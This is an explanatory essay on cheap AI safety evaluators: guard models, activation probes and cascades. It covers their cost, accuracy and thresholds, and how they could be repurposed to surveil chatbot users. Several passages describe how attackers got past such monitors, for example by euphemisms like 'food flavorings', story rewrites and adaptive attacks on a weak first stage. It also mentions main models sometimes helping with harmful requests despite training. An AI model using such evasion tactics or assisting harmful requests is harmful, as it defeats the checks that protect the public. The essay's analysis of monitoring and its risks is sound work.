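# Cheap AI evaluators and the monitoring of AI users: surveillance risks, privacy and governance

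## What happens to a conversation with an AI system after it is sent?

Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems check much of what people type, and much of what the systems answer, for dangerous or prohibited content. There is too much text for human staff to read, so the companies leave most of the checking to other AI models, which are usually smaller and cheaper than the one that writes the answers. A checking model, or evaluator, reads a conversation and scores it against a policy that sets out what users and the system may not do. Engineers also call it a guard model, a safety classifier or a judge.

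AI companies have good reason to use evaluators, because some people ask chatbots for help with weapons, fraud or the abuse of children, and the main model sometimes helps them despite its training. But if a tool can search every conversation for bomb-making, an AI company, an employer or a state could use the same tool to search for something else. How serious this risk is depends on details such as what the company keeps and whose name is attached to it.

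### One message, step by step

Suppose a chemistry teacher preparing a lesson on home safety types "Which cleaning products make poisonous gas when you mix them?" into a lesson-planning app. The app's maker rents its AI model from an AI company, so the app sends her question to that company's servers, along with the app's own standing instructions and the earlier turns of the chat. Encryption protects the text on the way, but the servers then decrypt it because the model in an ordinary service needs readable text.

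An evaluator checks the teacher's question. Microsoft, which sells businesses access to models from OpenAI and others, scores prompts and answers in real time and filters them according to preset thresholds. If the question scores above a threshold, the teacher gets a refusal or an error message. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, which an evaluator also checks.

The answer needs its own check because a harmless question can draw a harmful answer, and a model can politely refuse an appalling question. But the question can affect how an evaluator labels the answer. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. The evaluator Qwen3Guard labelled the answers unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the question was unsafe. The difference was 6 points for the team's own evaluator, LLaDA-Guard,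 and close to zero for two others that use separate templates for questions and answers.

Chatbots usually show an answer a few words at a time as they produce it. OpenAI offers app makers scores for both the question and the answer, but the scores for a streamed answer arrive only after the last word, when an app that doesn't wait for them has already shown the text. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can hold back the stream until extra checks finish, in which case the teacher would see a pause and then either her answer or nothing.

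By default, OpenAI then creates abuse monitoring logs for use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the evaluators' results. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. Some features also need to store conversations to function, in some cases until the customer deletes them, and the app's maker may well have its own database. Other copies may therefore remain after the teacher deletes the chat from her screen.

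Most messages never reach a human reviewer. At Microsoft, software checks for signs of recurring abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample by default, and employees review it where necessary. Employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. After a team manager approves, they retrieve the text by request number from secured workstations.

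The last step is deleting the prompts and answers, though the AI company may retain them for some time after the user has received the answer. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the company agrees not to store a customer's prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it approves, and the app's maker would have to apply, not the teacher. OpenAI also makes exceptions to ZDR, for instance for images that may show child sexual abuse.

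An organisation can go further with on-premises deployment, running the model, the evaluator or both on hardware that it controls. The evaluator may not need much hardware. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that anyone can download and run on a single data-centre graphics processor.

### What an evaluator takes in and gives out

Iris Content Guard scores a user's request, with or without the system's answer, using the earlier turns as context. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of fourteen categories of harm, including fraud, self-harm and chemical weapons. It generates no text. It also does not need the policy as input, because it has learned the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI's free moderation model works in much the same way and adds a yes-or-no flag. Its categories are broad. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information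 for developers* (2026), the phrase "how to shoplift" is enough to fit the category "illicit".

Other evaluators take the policy as text, alongside the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such model, which returns a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. An operator can make it look for something new by editing the policy, whereas a traditional classifier needs retraining. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reproduces the standard instructions for another evaluator. They list categories from "Drug Crimes" to "Social Disruption" and leave space for the operator's own policy and for an explanation.

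The largest version of the evaluator in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels a conversation in about 57 milliseconds. Because explanations take time to write and nobody reads most of them, a separate component writes a readable explanation only when an auditor wants one, which takes another 245 milliseconds.

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which the evaluator flags a conversation as a possible policy violation. If the teacher's question scores 0.4 for chemical weapons, it passes with a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged with a threshold of 0.3. Iris Content Guard has a default threshold of 0.5, and Ovalle and colleagues advise each team to set its own, using a labelled sample of its own conversations. In their tests, a threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe requests caught 78.6% of harmful ones, and one that flagged at most 10% caught 88.6%. Whoever chooses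 between these settings has to judge how many innocent people to flag in order to catch more harmful requests.

LLaDA-Guard shows what a score can and cannot mean. For a piece of text *x* it calculates

*s* = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe),

that is, how much better the label "unsafe" accounts for the words than the label "safe" does. Above zero, the evaluator calls the text unsafe. A standard formula turns *s* into a probability, but only on the assumption that safe and unsafe messages are equally common to begin with. In a lesson-planning app they are surely not, so a score of 0.9 there does not mean that nine in ten such messages are dangerous.

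Sometimes the policy itself is uncertain. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a middle label, "Controversial", for text that people may reasonably judge safe or unsafe depending on context or policy. The operator decides whether to treat such text as unsafe. When Ovalle and colleagues tested the model, changing that setting raised the share of safe requests flagged from 5.9% to 29.3%.

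### Scoring, blocking, storing and linking

People arguing about AI monitoring tend to treat four different acts as one: scoring a message, blocking it, storing it, and linking the result to a person. A company can do most of these without the others.

Scoring a conversation does not by itself change the answer the user receives. When an app asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with an answer, the main model still writes the answer as usual. OpenAI tells app makers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic block, partly because an appropriate refusal can be flagged for mentioning the harmful thing it is refusing.

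A system can respond to a flagged message without blocking it. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) compares a system that replaces the answer with a fixed refusal to one that puts the evaluator's risk label and explanation before the user's message and leaves the response to the main model. The first would refuse the teacher's request, while the second might give her the list of products and a warning not to try it.

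Storage does not depend on a conversation being scored or flagged. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring log for its standalone moderation service, which only scores content. For ordinary text generation, it keeps a log by default, whether or not anything is flagged.

OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that app makers send a "safety identifier" with each request. The identifier is a string unique to each user, which the app makes by hashing a username or email address instead of sending the name or address itself. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes it as a stable way to trace activity to an individual end user. OpenAI can then block one abuser without cutting off the app's other users. It blocks an identifier from its models when it has high confidence that a violation occurred, and says that it cannot currently unblock one. The app's maker can still tell who the user is, because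 it has the original username or email address and can match it to the string.

### Moderation, monitoring and surveillance

Moderation is checking content in order to block, limit or correct it. It requires scoring the content and responding to the score, but not keeping a record. Monitoring is checking conversations over time, with results that someone can store or link to an account. Surveillance is monitoring of people that someone can use to identify, profile, influence or punish them.

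| Case | Scoring | Blocking | Storing | Linking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked request that leaves no record | Yes | Yes | No | No | Moderation |
| A score kept on an account for years | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Surveillance |
| A count of topics across many users | Yes, by topic | No | Totals only | No | Monitoring |

If a request is blocked and no record is kept, the teacher loses her answer, possibly unfairly, but nobody can hold the question against her next year. However, a company can truthfully say that it stores no conversations and still be doing more than moderation. For customers with its modified form of abuse monitoring, Microsoft stores no prompts for human review, yet it may still run automated review and restrict a customer whose use suggests severe or recurring abuse. Detecting recurring abuse requires keeping some record, even if it is only a tally against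 the account.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven, so a score could outlast the chat by five years. If a teacher's chat about a lesson plan on chemical weapons were flagged, someone who looked up the account in the sixth year could find a score for chemical weapons without the lesson plan that explains it. Keeping scores this long has a sensible purpose, because a system that kept them only briefly would miss a person who returns to the same scheme every few months.

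The definition is wide enough to cover a company that keeps records on repeat offenders, and some may find that too wide. It is based on what the records make possible and leaves open whether keeping them is justified. This seems better than basing it on the company's intentions, which can change while the records remain.

A count of conversation topics need not expose individual users, provided each topic covers enough people. Anthropic's Clio system uses Claude to group conversations by topic, with instructions to leave out private details, and sets a minimum number of users or conversations for each group. The Anthropic Insights programme, which produces cluster descriptions and tallies, also drops small clusters. Without such a minimum, a count of topics from an office of six people would hardly be anonymous. Software still has to process individual conversations to produce the count,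 but individual users are protected because the output has no row for each of them. A company that also retains the conversations could run the analysis again and keep the names.

Some of the people who build evaluators have raised the danger. Lek and colleagues warn in their paper's ethics statement that a guard model could serve "overbroad filtering, censorship, or surveillance if deployed under inappropriate policies". They ask for validation of each policy, monitoring after deployment and human review of high-impact decisions. The statement is short, and the team ran no experiment on misuse, but it locates the danger in the policy, as does the design of the newer evaluators.

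OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating, and notes that the model can label content for purposes other than safety. An employer could use it to find staff who talk about forming a union, or a ministry could use it to find its critics, by pasting in a description of them rather than retraining the model.

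## What does it cost to check every conversation?

An operator can rewrite an evaluator's policy in minutes but must pay for every conversation the evaluator reads. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking everything with a model about as capable as the main one could double the cost of the service.

AI companies lower the cost by using smaller models, reusing calculations the main model has already done, and saving the expensive evaluator for conversations that look suspicious. Engineers usually report the computing that the checks add as a percentage of what the main model uses, which they call overhead.

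### Smaller evaluators

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a number the model learns in training, so an evaluator with a tenth of the main model's parameters does about a tenth of the work on the same text. It saves further work by writing little or nothing.

Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" were separate models of this kind, trained on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. One evaluator read the question and returned a single token, while another scored the answer without writing anything. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic estimated the overhead by counting the tokens in 1,000 random exchanges from Claude's real traffic. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*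 reports that the evaluators cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Some evaluators are far smaller. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a family of models with 145 to 209 million parameters that score a text in a single pass. A compact version handled 193 requests a second on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A billion checks a day is about 11,600 a second, so around 60 A100s could handle them if traffic were even through the day. If each rented for $2 an hour, they would cost about $2,900 a day.

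The small evaluators did respectably on standard tests. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts caught, and has a maximum of 100. The largest small evaluator averaged 76.9. Llama Guard 3, an evaluator from Meta with 8 billion parameters, averaged 75.3, and YuFeng-XGuard, also with 8 billion, scored highest, at 86.4. The small models lagged most at judging answers rather than questions and at judging text in many languages.

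### Probes and retrained layers

A probe is cheaper still, because the main model has already done most of the work. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. These carry information about what the text means, and engineers can train a very small classifier to pick out the pattern that harmful text tends to produce. For the token at position *t*, the probe calculates

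*s*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*).

Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at that token, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down, and the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns it into a score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1. Training the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones.

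*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed for two ways of monitoring Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. A probe that reads every layer of the model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate evaluator with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe still has to combine the scores of all the tokens into one. Averaging works badly for long prompts, where one dangerous sentence may sit among pages of harmless text. Suppose that 990 tokens score 0.1 and ten tokens in a row score 0.9. The average is 0.108, which is hardly different from that of a harmless prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), used a moving average instead:

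*m*ₜ = α*s*ₜ + (1 − α)*m*ₜ₋₁, starting from *m*₀ = 0.

The running score after token *t* is *m*ₜ, and *m*ₜ₋₁ is the running score one token earlier. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest token counts. The team chose 0.5, so each new running score is halfway between the newest token's score and the previous running score. The prompt's final score is the highest value that *m* reaches. In the example, the dangerous passage raises *m* from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and almost 0.9 by the tenth token. One stray token with a score of 0.9 would raise it only to 0.5.

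A probe computes little more than a weighted sum. To build a more powerful classifier, engineers can copy the main model's last layer and retrain the copy. The copy takes its input from the earlier layers, which have run anyway, and the original last layer still produces the answers. In the Anthropic study, researchers added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether it contained information that could enable biological harm, and trained the copied layer to complete the reply with "harmful" or "not".

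### Anthropic's comparison of the methods

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts, and the team disguised many of them with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates. The team tested each method on about 6,500 other harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people Anthropic had invited to attack its safeguards. It measured how many each method caught at thresholds that flagged between 0.1% and 10% of harmless prompts.

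The study used separate classifiers of different sizes as a baseline. Anthropic had found that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to computing costs, and the largest of the study's small classifiers added about the same percentage.

| Method | Added computing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 25% | Yardstick |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About as good as the 25% classifier |
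| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Whole-prompt average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |

The figures are illustrative because the real ones would reveal confidential details of Anthropic's models. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the ranking is reliable enough, since a probe or a single layer needs much less computing than a separate model. Retraining more layers, up to sixteen, brought no clear improvement.

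### Cascades

A cascade combines a cheap evaluator that checks everything with a costly one that checks only what the cheap one passes on. Its cost is

total cost = first stage + *f* × second stage,

where *f* is the share of conversations that reach the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count *f* on harmless conversations alone, because harmful ones make up a negligible part of real traffic.

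If a probe uses 0.1% of the main model's computing and passes 5% of traffic to a classifier that uses as much computing as the main model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the classifier, so eliminating the probe's computing would cut the total by only 0.1 percentage points, while halving *f*, the share of traffic passed on, would cut it by 2.5. With a classifier that uses 25% as much computing as the main model, the total falls to 1.35%.

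In the study, cascades that began with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cost less than a tenth as much as checking everything with the largest classifier, without a significant loss of detection. Some did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. According to the team, this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first clears some harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

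The study's largest gap is that it did not test adaptive attacks, in which people who know about a particular defence adjust their prompts until one gets through. The team reused prompts from attackers who had been working against other Claude models with other safeguards. A cascade may be especially vulnerable to adaptive attacks, because an attacker who fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. The study also covered only biological weapons, and it tested the methods only on prompts, so it could not show how well they judge answers. The small separate classifiers might have done better with more training, which would narrow the probes' advantage.

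### What companies run now

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted to build a system that could withstand deliberate attack. They found that attackers had got past Anthropic's original evaluators by, for example, having Claude refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". An evaluator that read only the answer couldn't tell what the words stood for. Reading the question and answer together halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but made the checks 50% more expensive.

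The team then turned to cascades, and the formula accounts well for the savings. In the first version, a small evaluator costing about a third as much as the larger one read everything and passed on about 10%. The total comes to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of using the larger evaluator alone. In the final version, a probe replaced the small evaluator and passed on 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, for a total of about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving the team reports.

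The final system uses 3.5% of the original evaluators' computing, not 3.5% of the main model's. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% computing overhead on Claude Opus 4's traffic.

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that draws detailed answers to all eight test questions. This largely fills the gap left by the earlier study, at least for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some caution is still warranted, because experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version of the cascade without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

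Google DeepMind's results are less reassuring. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. The probes were nearly as accurate as evaluators based on full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google's cascade relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Gemini model. When Flash checked 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could make fewer errors than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide.

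A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. The moving-average probe missed 2%, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security that ran over several turns. A probe that took weighted averages over every stretch of ten tokens and kept the highest missed 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless long prompts. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

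None of this did much to stop adaptive attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, 42% got past the team's chosen probe and 21% got past Flash. Anthropic's better results may be partly due to the subject, since a request to find a security flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's system also reads the answer as Claude writes it, whereas Google's evaluators in this study read only the prompt.

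OpenAI uses cascades too. In domains such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out relevant content, and a reasoning model then reviews it against a detailed policy. In some launches, such reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring of all use that involves tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes this monitoring as having "significant compute cost". It is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by the user.

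The gap between 1% and 16% is partly due to scope. Anthropic's 1% covers a search for a few kinds of weapons, which hardly anyone discusses. A policy that covered common subjects would send more conversations to the second stage. If *f* rose from 5% to 30% in the example with a 25% classifier, the overhead would rise from 1.35% to 7.6%.

A cascade can be made entirely of probes, without a language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes one that runs more complex calculations only when the simpler ones leave the result uncertain. On Gemma 3 27B, this design often performed as well as running all the calculations, while using only slightly more parameters than a simple probe.

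The overhead figures leave out some of the costs of probes. Engineers must train a probe for each model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) also point out in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that an app maker that rents its model from another company has no access to the model's activations. The lesson-planning app would have to use a separate evaluator or rely on the AI company's checks.

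Changing what a probe looks for is also harder than editing a written policy, since it normally takes new examples and retraining. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) instead train a detector to recognise small elements of behaviour in the activations, such as making a threat or asking for personal information, and let operators combine them into rules. A rule against phishing, for example, fires when the model is creating content that tells the reader to click on something, grant access or hand over personal information. Operators can write new rules without retraining, provided that the detector already recognises the elements.

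### What a check costs, and how often it agrees with people

An organisation that doesn't run the main model itself will care more about the price per check. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared prices and accuracy on 11,100 answers from 11 model configurations, all labelled for safety by people. Some of the prompts made a harmful request openly, but most used one of 11 jailbreak methods, so these are hard cases.

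The team wanted to know whether small models could judge better by arguing. In its system, one agent looks for safety violations in an answer, another defends the answer, and a third gives a verdict after up to three rounds of debate. All three can run on the same small model, such as Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The measure of accuracy is Cohen's kappa, written κ, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

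κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the evaluator and the people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels an answer "unsafe". Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose people label 30% of the answers unsafe, which is close to the average across the benchmark's methods. An evaluator that labels every answer safe matches their labels 70% of the time, but its κ is 0 because chance agreement is also 70%. For an evaluator that also labels 30% unsafe, chance agreement is 58%, and a κ of 0.76 means that it matches people's labels on about 90% of answers.

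| Evaluator | Price per check | κ | Price of a billion checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.000903 | 0.76 | $903,000 |
| Qwen3-14B, three-round debate | $0.000413 | 0.73 | $413,000 |
| Qwen3-14B, without debate or other aids | $0.000060 | 0.52 | $60,000 |
| Llama Guard 3 | $0.000012 | About 0 | $12,000 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, may have had a small advantage. Annotators rechecked answers where the first human score differed widely from GPT-4o's or another model's. They did not see the models' scores, but the recheck corrected human mistakes mainly where a model's score differed from the human one, and left in place mistakes that the models shared.

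Llama Guard 3's result is surprising because it did reasonably well in Minko and colleagues' comparison, including a score of 98.5 on a set of plainly harmful requests. One likely reason it failed here is that the harm was disguised. Another may be that Llama Guard 3 was trained on its own categories of harm, while the annotators judged whether an answer would materially help someone do harm.

Small evaluators are not always worse than large ones. OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores on two public test sets of 82.9 and 79.9 for the smaller of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, and 79.8 and 81.0 for the much larger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. But neither test set consists mainly of jailbreaks, and the smaller model has 21 billion parameters, many more than the smallest guard models.

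The prices in the table date from July and August 2025. In April 2026, Llama Guard 3 cost $0.02 per million input tokens, according to the price list *Llama Guard 3 8B API Pricing*. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, cost nine times as much in October 2026, at $0.18, according to LLM Reference's *Using Llama Guard 4 12B on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, listed the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens in April 2026.

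If each check involves 1,000 tokens of conversation and policy, a billion checks cost about $20,000 with Llama Guard 3, $180,000 with Llama Guard 4, and $135,000 with gpt-oss-safeguard, assuming the last also uses 200 tokens of reasoning per check. Specialized hardware could lower these costs. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company designs chips, estimate that a chip built around one small model would use 690 times less energy per token than a current Nvidia processor serving the same twelve users. They have not yet manufactured it.

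Even GPT-4o costs less than a tenth of a cent per check. Large AI companies can afford to check every conversation, and so could others with less benign aims. Suppose a company uses Llama Guard 3 to check a billion conversations a day and passes 5% of them to GPT-4o. At 2025 prices, this costs about $57,000 a day, instead of $903,000 to check them all with GPT-4o. But a cheap evaluator is of little use if it fails on the cases that matter. A κ of zero means that an evaluator flags harmful conversations no more often than harmless ones. If Llama Guard 3 did as badly on the company's jailbreaks as it did on the benchmark, it would pass only about one in twenty of them to GPT-4o.

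## Why could cheaper checking lead to surveillance?

Checking is now cheap enough for a large company or a state to search every conversation, whether for weapons or for something else. The fear that this will lead to surveillance rests on five claims:

1. Cost used to limit how many people anyone could watch.
2. Evaluators remove much of that cost.
3. An operator can turn an evaluator from one purpose to another by changing its instructions.
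4. Those who hold the conversations have reasons to widen the search.
5. Being watched harms people even if nobody punishes them.

The claims about cost and instructions are well supported. The claim about motives is partly a forecast, and the research on harm is less conclusive than its headlines suggest.

### The price of following someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court ruled that police had carried out a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts such searches. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In the eighteenth century, he noted, a constable would have had to hide in the suspect's coach to do the same job.

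Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) worked them out in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour. Following a car secretly takes five agents in five cars, so that one can stay behind the suspect whichever way he turns. With running costs, that comes to $275 an hour, or $184,800 for four weeks. A GPS tracker costs $240 for the same four weeks, 770 times less, and most of that pays for the agents who fit and remove the device. An older radio "beeper", which two agents still had to follow by car, cost $70,760.

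As a rule of thumb, Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new police technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the record of the Supreme Court, which let police follow beepers on public roads in the 1980s and later objected to GPS tracking.

Their figures cover only the collection of information, not the work of going through it afterwards. That work hardly matters for a car, because a list of places is quick to read, but for conversations it is nearly the whole cost. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where a person went, what they bought and whom they met, while one hired to spy reports what the person said. Both are surveillance in the wider sense,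 but computers made only the first kind cheap, because software could sort locations and purchases long ago, while somebody still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

Even East Germany, which watched its citizens on a large scale, ran into this limit. It kept dossiers on only a little more than a third of them, according to Marthews and Tucker in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017).

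### What evaluators make cheap

A person takes about three minutes to read a conversation of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which costs $2.50 at the FBI agent's rate. At 2026 prices, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model can check the same conversation for less than a fiftieth of a cent. That is over 10,000 times cheaper, far beyond the tenfold fall in cost in Bankston and Soltani's test. Reading a billion conversations a day without software would take more than six million people working eight hours each.

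Keyword searches were cheap before language models existed, but they are crude. An employer who searched staff messages for "union" would also find messages about the European Union and people's wedding plans, and would miss an organiser who never used the word. An AI evaluator can tell these messages apart. Schneier expects that whoever holds the text will be able to ask who has discussed a subject in the past month, who is planning to attend a protest, or whom a particular person trusts with secrets. If the text has been kept, they can also ask about last year. They don't need to start with a suspect, because they can search for everyone who fits a description.

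Cheap evaluators make many mistakes, and some fail badly when people disguise their requests. This weakness gives ordinary users little protection from surveillance, because someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter to a member of parliament has no reason to disguise the request, unlike someone who wants help with a weapon.

A stronger limit is that evaluators make conversations cheaper to read but not to investigate. If an evaluator flagged 1% of a billion daily conversations, people would have 10 million to look into each day, more than any police force could handle. Software can suspend an account or lower a score without human help, however, so the first effects of cheaper reading are likely to be automatic penalties rather than arrests.

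### From weapons to politics

If an evaluator is given its policy as text, changing its purpose may take only a few new sentences. The two policies below are invented, but the same model could apply either one.

| | Biological weapons | Political affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Requests for steps to make, grow or spread a dangerous pathogen | Statements that suggest support for a party or opposition to it |
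| Do not flag | Textbook biology, news, history | Neutral questions, such as the date of an election |
| Output | Yes or no, with a reason | Yes or no, with a reason |
| Conversations affected | Very few | A great many |

To search for users' political opinions, the operator can keep the servers, the logs and the link to users' accounts as they are. This search would cost more to run, since politics is a common subject, and it might be less accurate. For example, a student who asks for help with a debating speech may disagree with it, but an evaluator could easily record the speech as her opinion. An operator who wants a rough list of opponents may not care much about such errors.

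Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned of this in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, when models were much weaker. The team, mostly from DeepMind, pointed out that a language model could learn to identify a particular kind of text from only a few examples, and that someone could use this to find political dissent at scale. Their example shows a model complying with a prompt to flag anything in a text that criticises the government. They labelled this an "anticipated risk", meaning that someone still had to establish how likely it was, and they ran no experiment on it.

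The team did have evidence that the technique could work. By 2020, language models were finding up to 95% of the hate speech that social networks removed, and finding dissent is the same kind of task. The technical part of the warning has since come true more fully than the team described, because an evaluator can follow a written policy without even the few examples that a probe needs. This doesn't establish whether anyone will use the technique to find dissent.

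### Who would want a wider search?

Schneier thinks advertisers will want this surveillance because what people talk about, worry about and keep secret is valuable to anyone with something to sell. Google once used the contents of Gmail messages to choose advertisements but stopped, which Schneier thinks was "almost certainly" because the keyword data was so poor. With better data, he expects some company to start again and the others to follow. He expects governments to use message contents too, since many already practise mass surveillance and little has been done to restrain it.

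This is a forecast, and the Gmail story can support the opposite conclusion. Google may have stopped partly because customers disliked it. AI companies also sell to law firms, hospitals and banks, which would leave a supplier that mined their conversations. Staff can object too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) notes that Google's contract for Project Maven, a US military programme to analyse drone images, ended in 2019 after employees protested. The programme continued without Google, though, so when one company refuses, another may simply do the work instead.

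Existing systems provide better evidence. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used by states, including number-plate cameras in the United States, face-recognition vans in the United Kingdom and a policing platform in China. They found that authorities had repurposed administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and that the systems' users often ignored rules meant to keep a human in charge. They had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies but found the same features in both, in different combinations. None of the six systems checks conversations with chatbots. The researchers also chose the systems because they were tools of surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so the comparison shows how data can spread to new uses but can't show how often this happens.

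The scope of monitoring can also widen without a decision by an organisation's leaders. *Why the New Surveillance Doesn't Feel Like Surveillance at All* (Cotton, 2026) mentions a Florida police officer accused of using Flock number-plate cameras to track his estranged wife's car hundreds of times. Someone with access to an evaluator and a store of conversations could monitor one person in a similar way by typing in a description of them.

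*Privacy Nicks* (2024) suggests why nobody may object in time. Privacy law often depends on what people reasonably expect, but people get used to being observed. Each small intrusion seems too minor to count, and then lowers the privacy people expect when the next one comes. An evaluator's scope could grow in this way. Few people would object to a search for nerve agents, and not many more would object if fraud were added. "Extremism" might come next, and its meaning would depend on who was in government.

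Pressure for surveillance could also come from users themselves. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) predicts that people will ask their AI assistants to vouch for them to employers, landlords and partners. Those with the best records will share them first. Everyone else will then look worse by comparison, so those with the next best records will share theirs, until not sharing looks suspicious. Economists call this "unraveling". More than 21 million US drivers already share driving data with insurers for discounts of up to 40%. The essay argues that privacy law cannot stop people from volunteering information, but a law could forbid employers and landlords from asking for it. The prediction assumes that people will come to trust an AI system's judgement of character, which is far from certain.

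### What states and companies have done so far

The documented cases are fewer than the forecasts, and none of them fits the argument exactly.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it traced to China. According to Hussain and Vincent, the users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would search social media for human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They had also used it to write sales pitches for the tool and to analyse screenshots of announcements for protests about Uyghur rights. ChatGPT therefore processed political speech for people who apparently wanted to serve a state, but they used it mostly to help build and sell the tool, and the speech came from social media rather than from conversations with a chatbot.

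A second case does involve what people type to an AI system. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with 646 politically sensitive prompts, all but two of them about topics written in Chinese, and 20 harmless prompts for comparison. DeepSeek's service sometimes returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Some part of the service evidently sorts text by its political content. An outsider can't tell from the error message whether a language model or a list of banned phrases does the sorting, or whether DeepSeek records who asked. The message therefore demonstrates political moderation but not surveillance, which would require a record.

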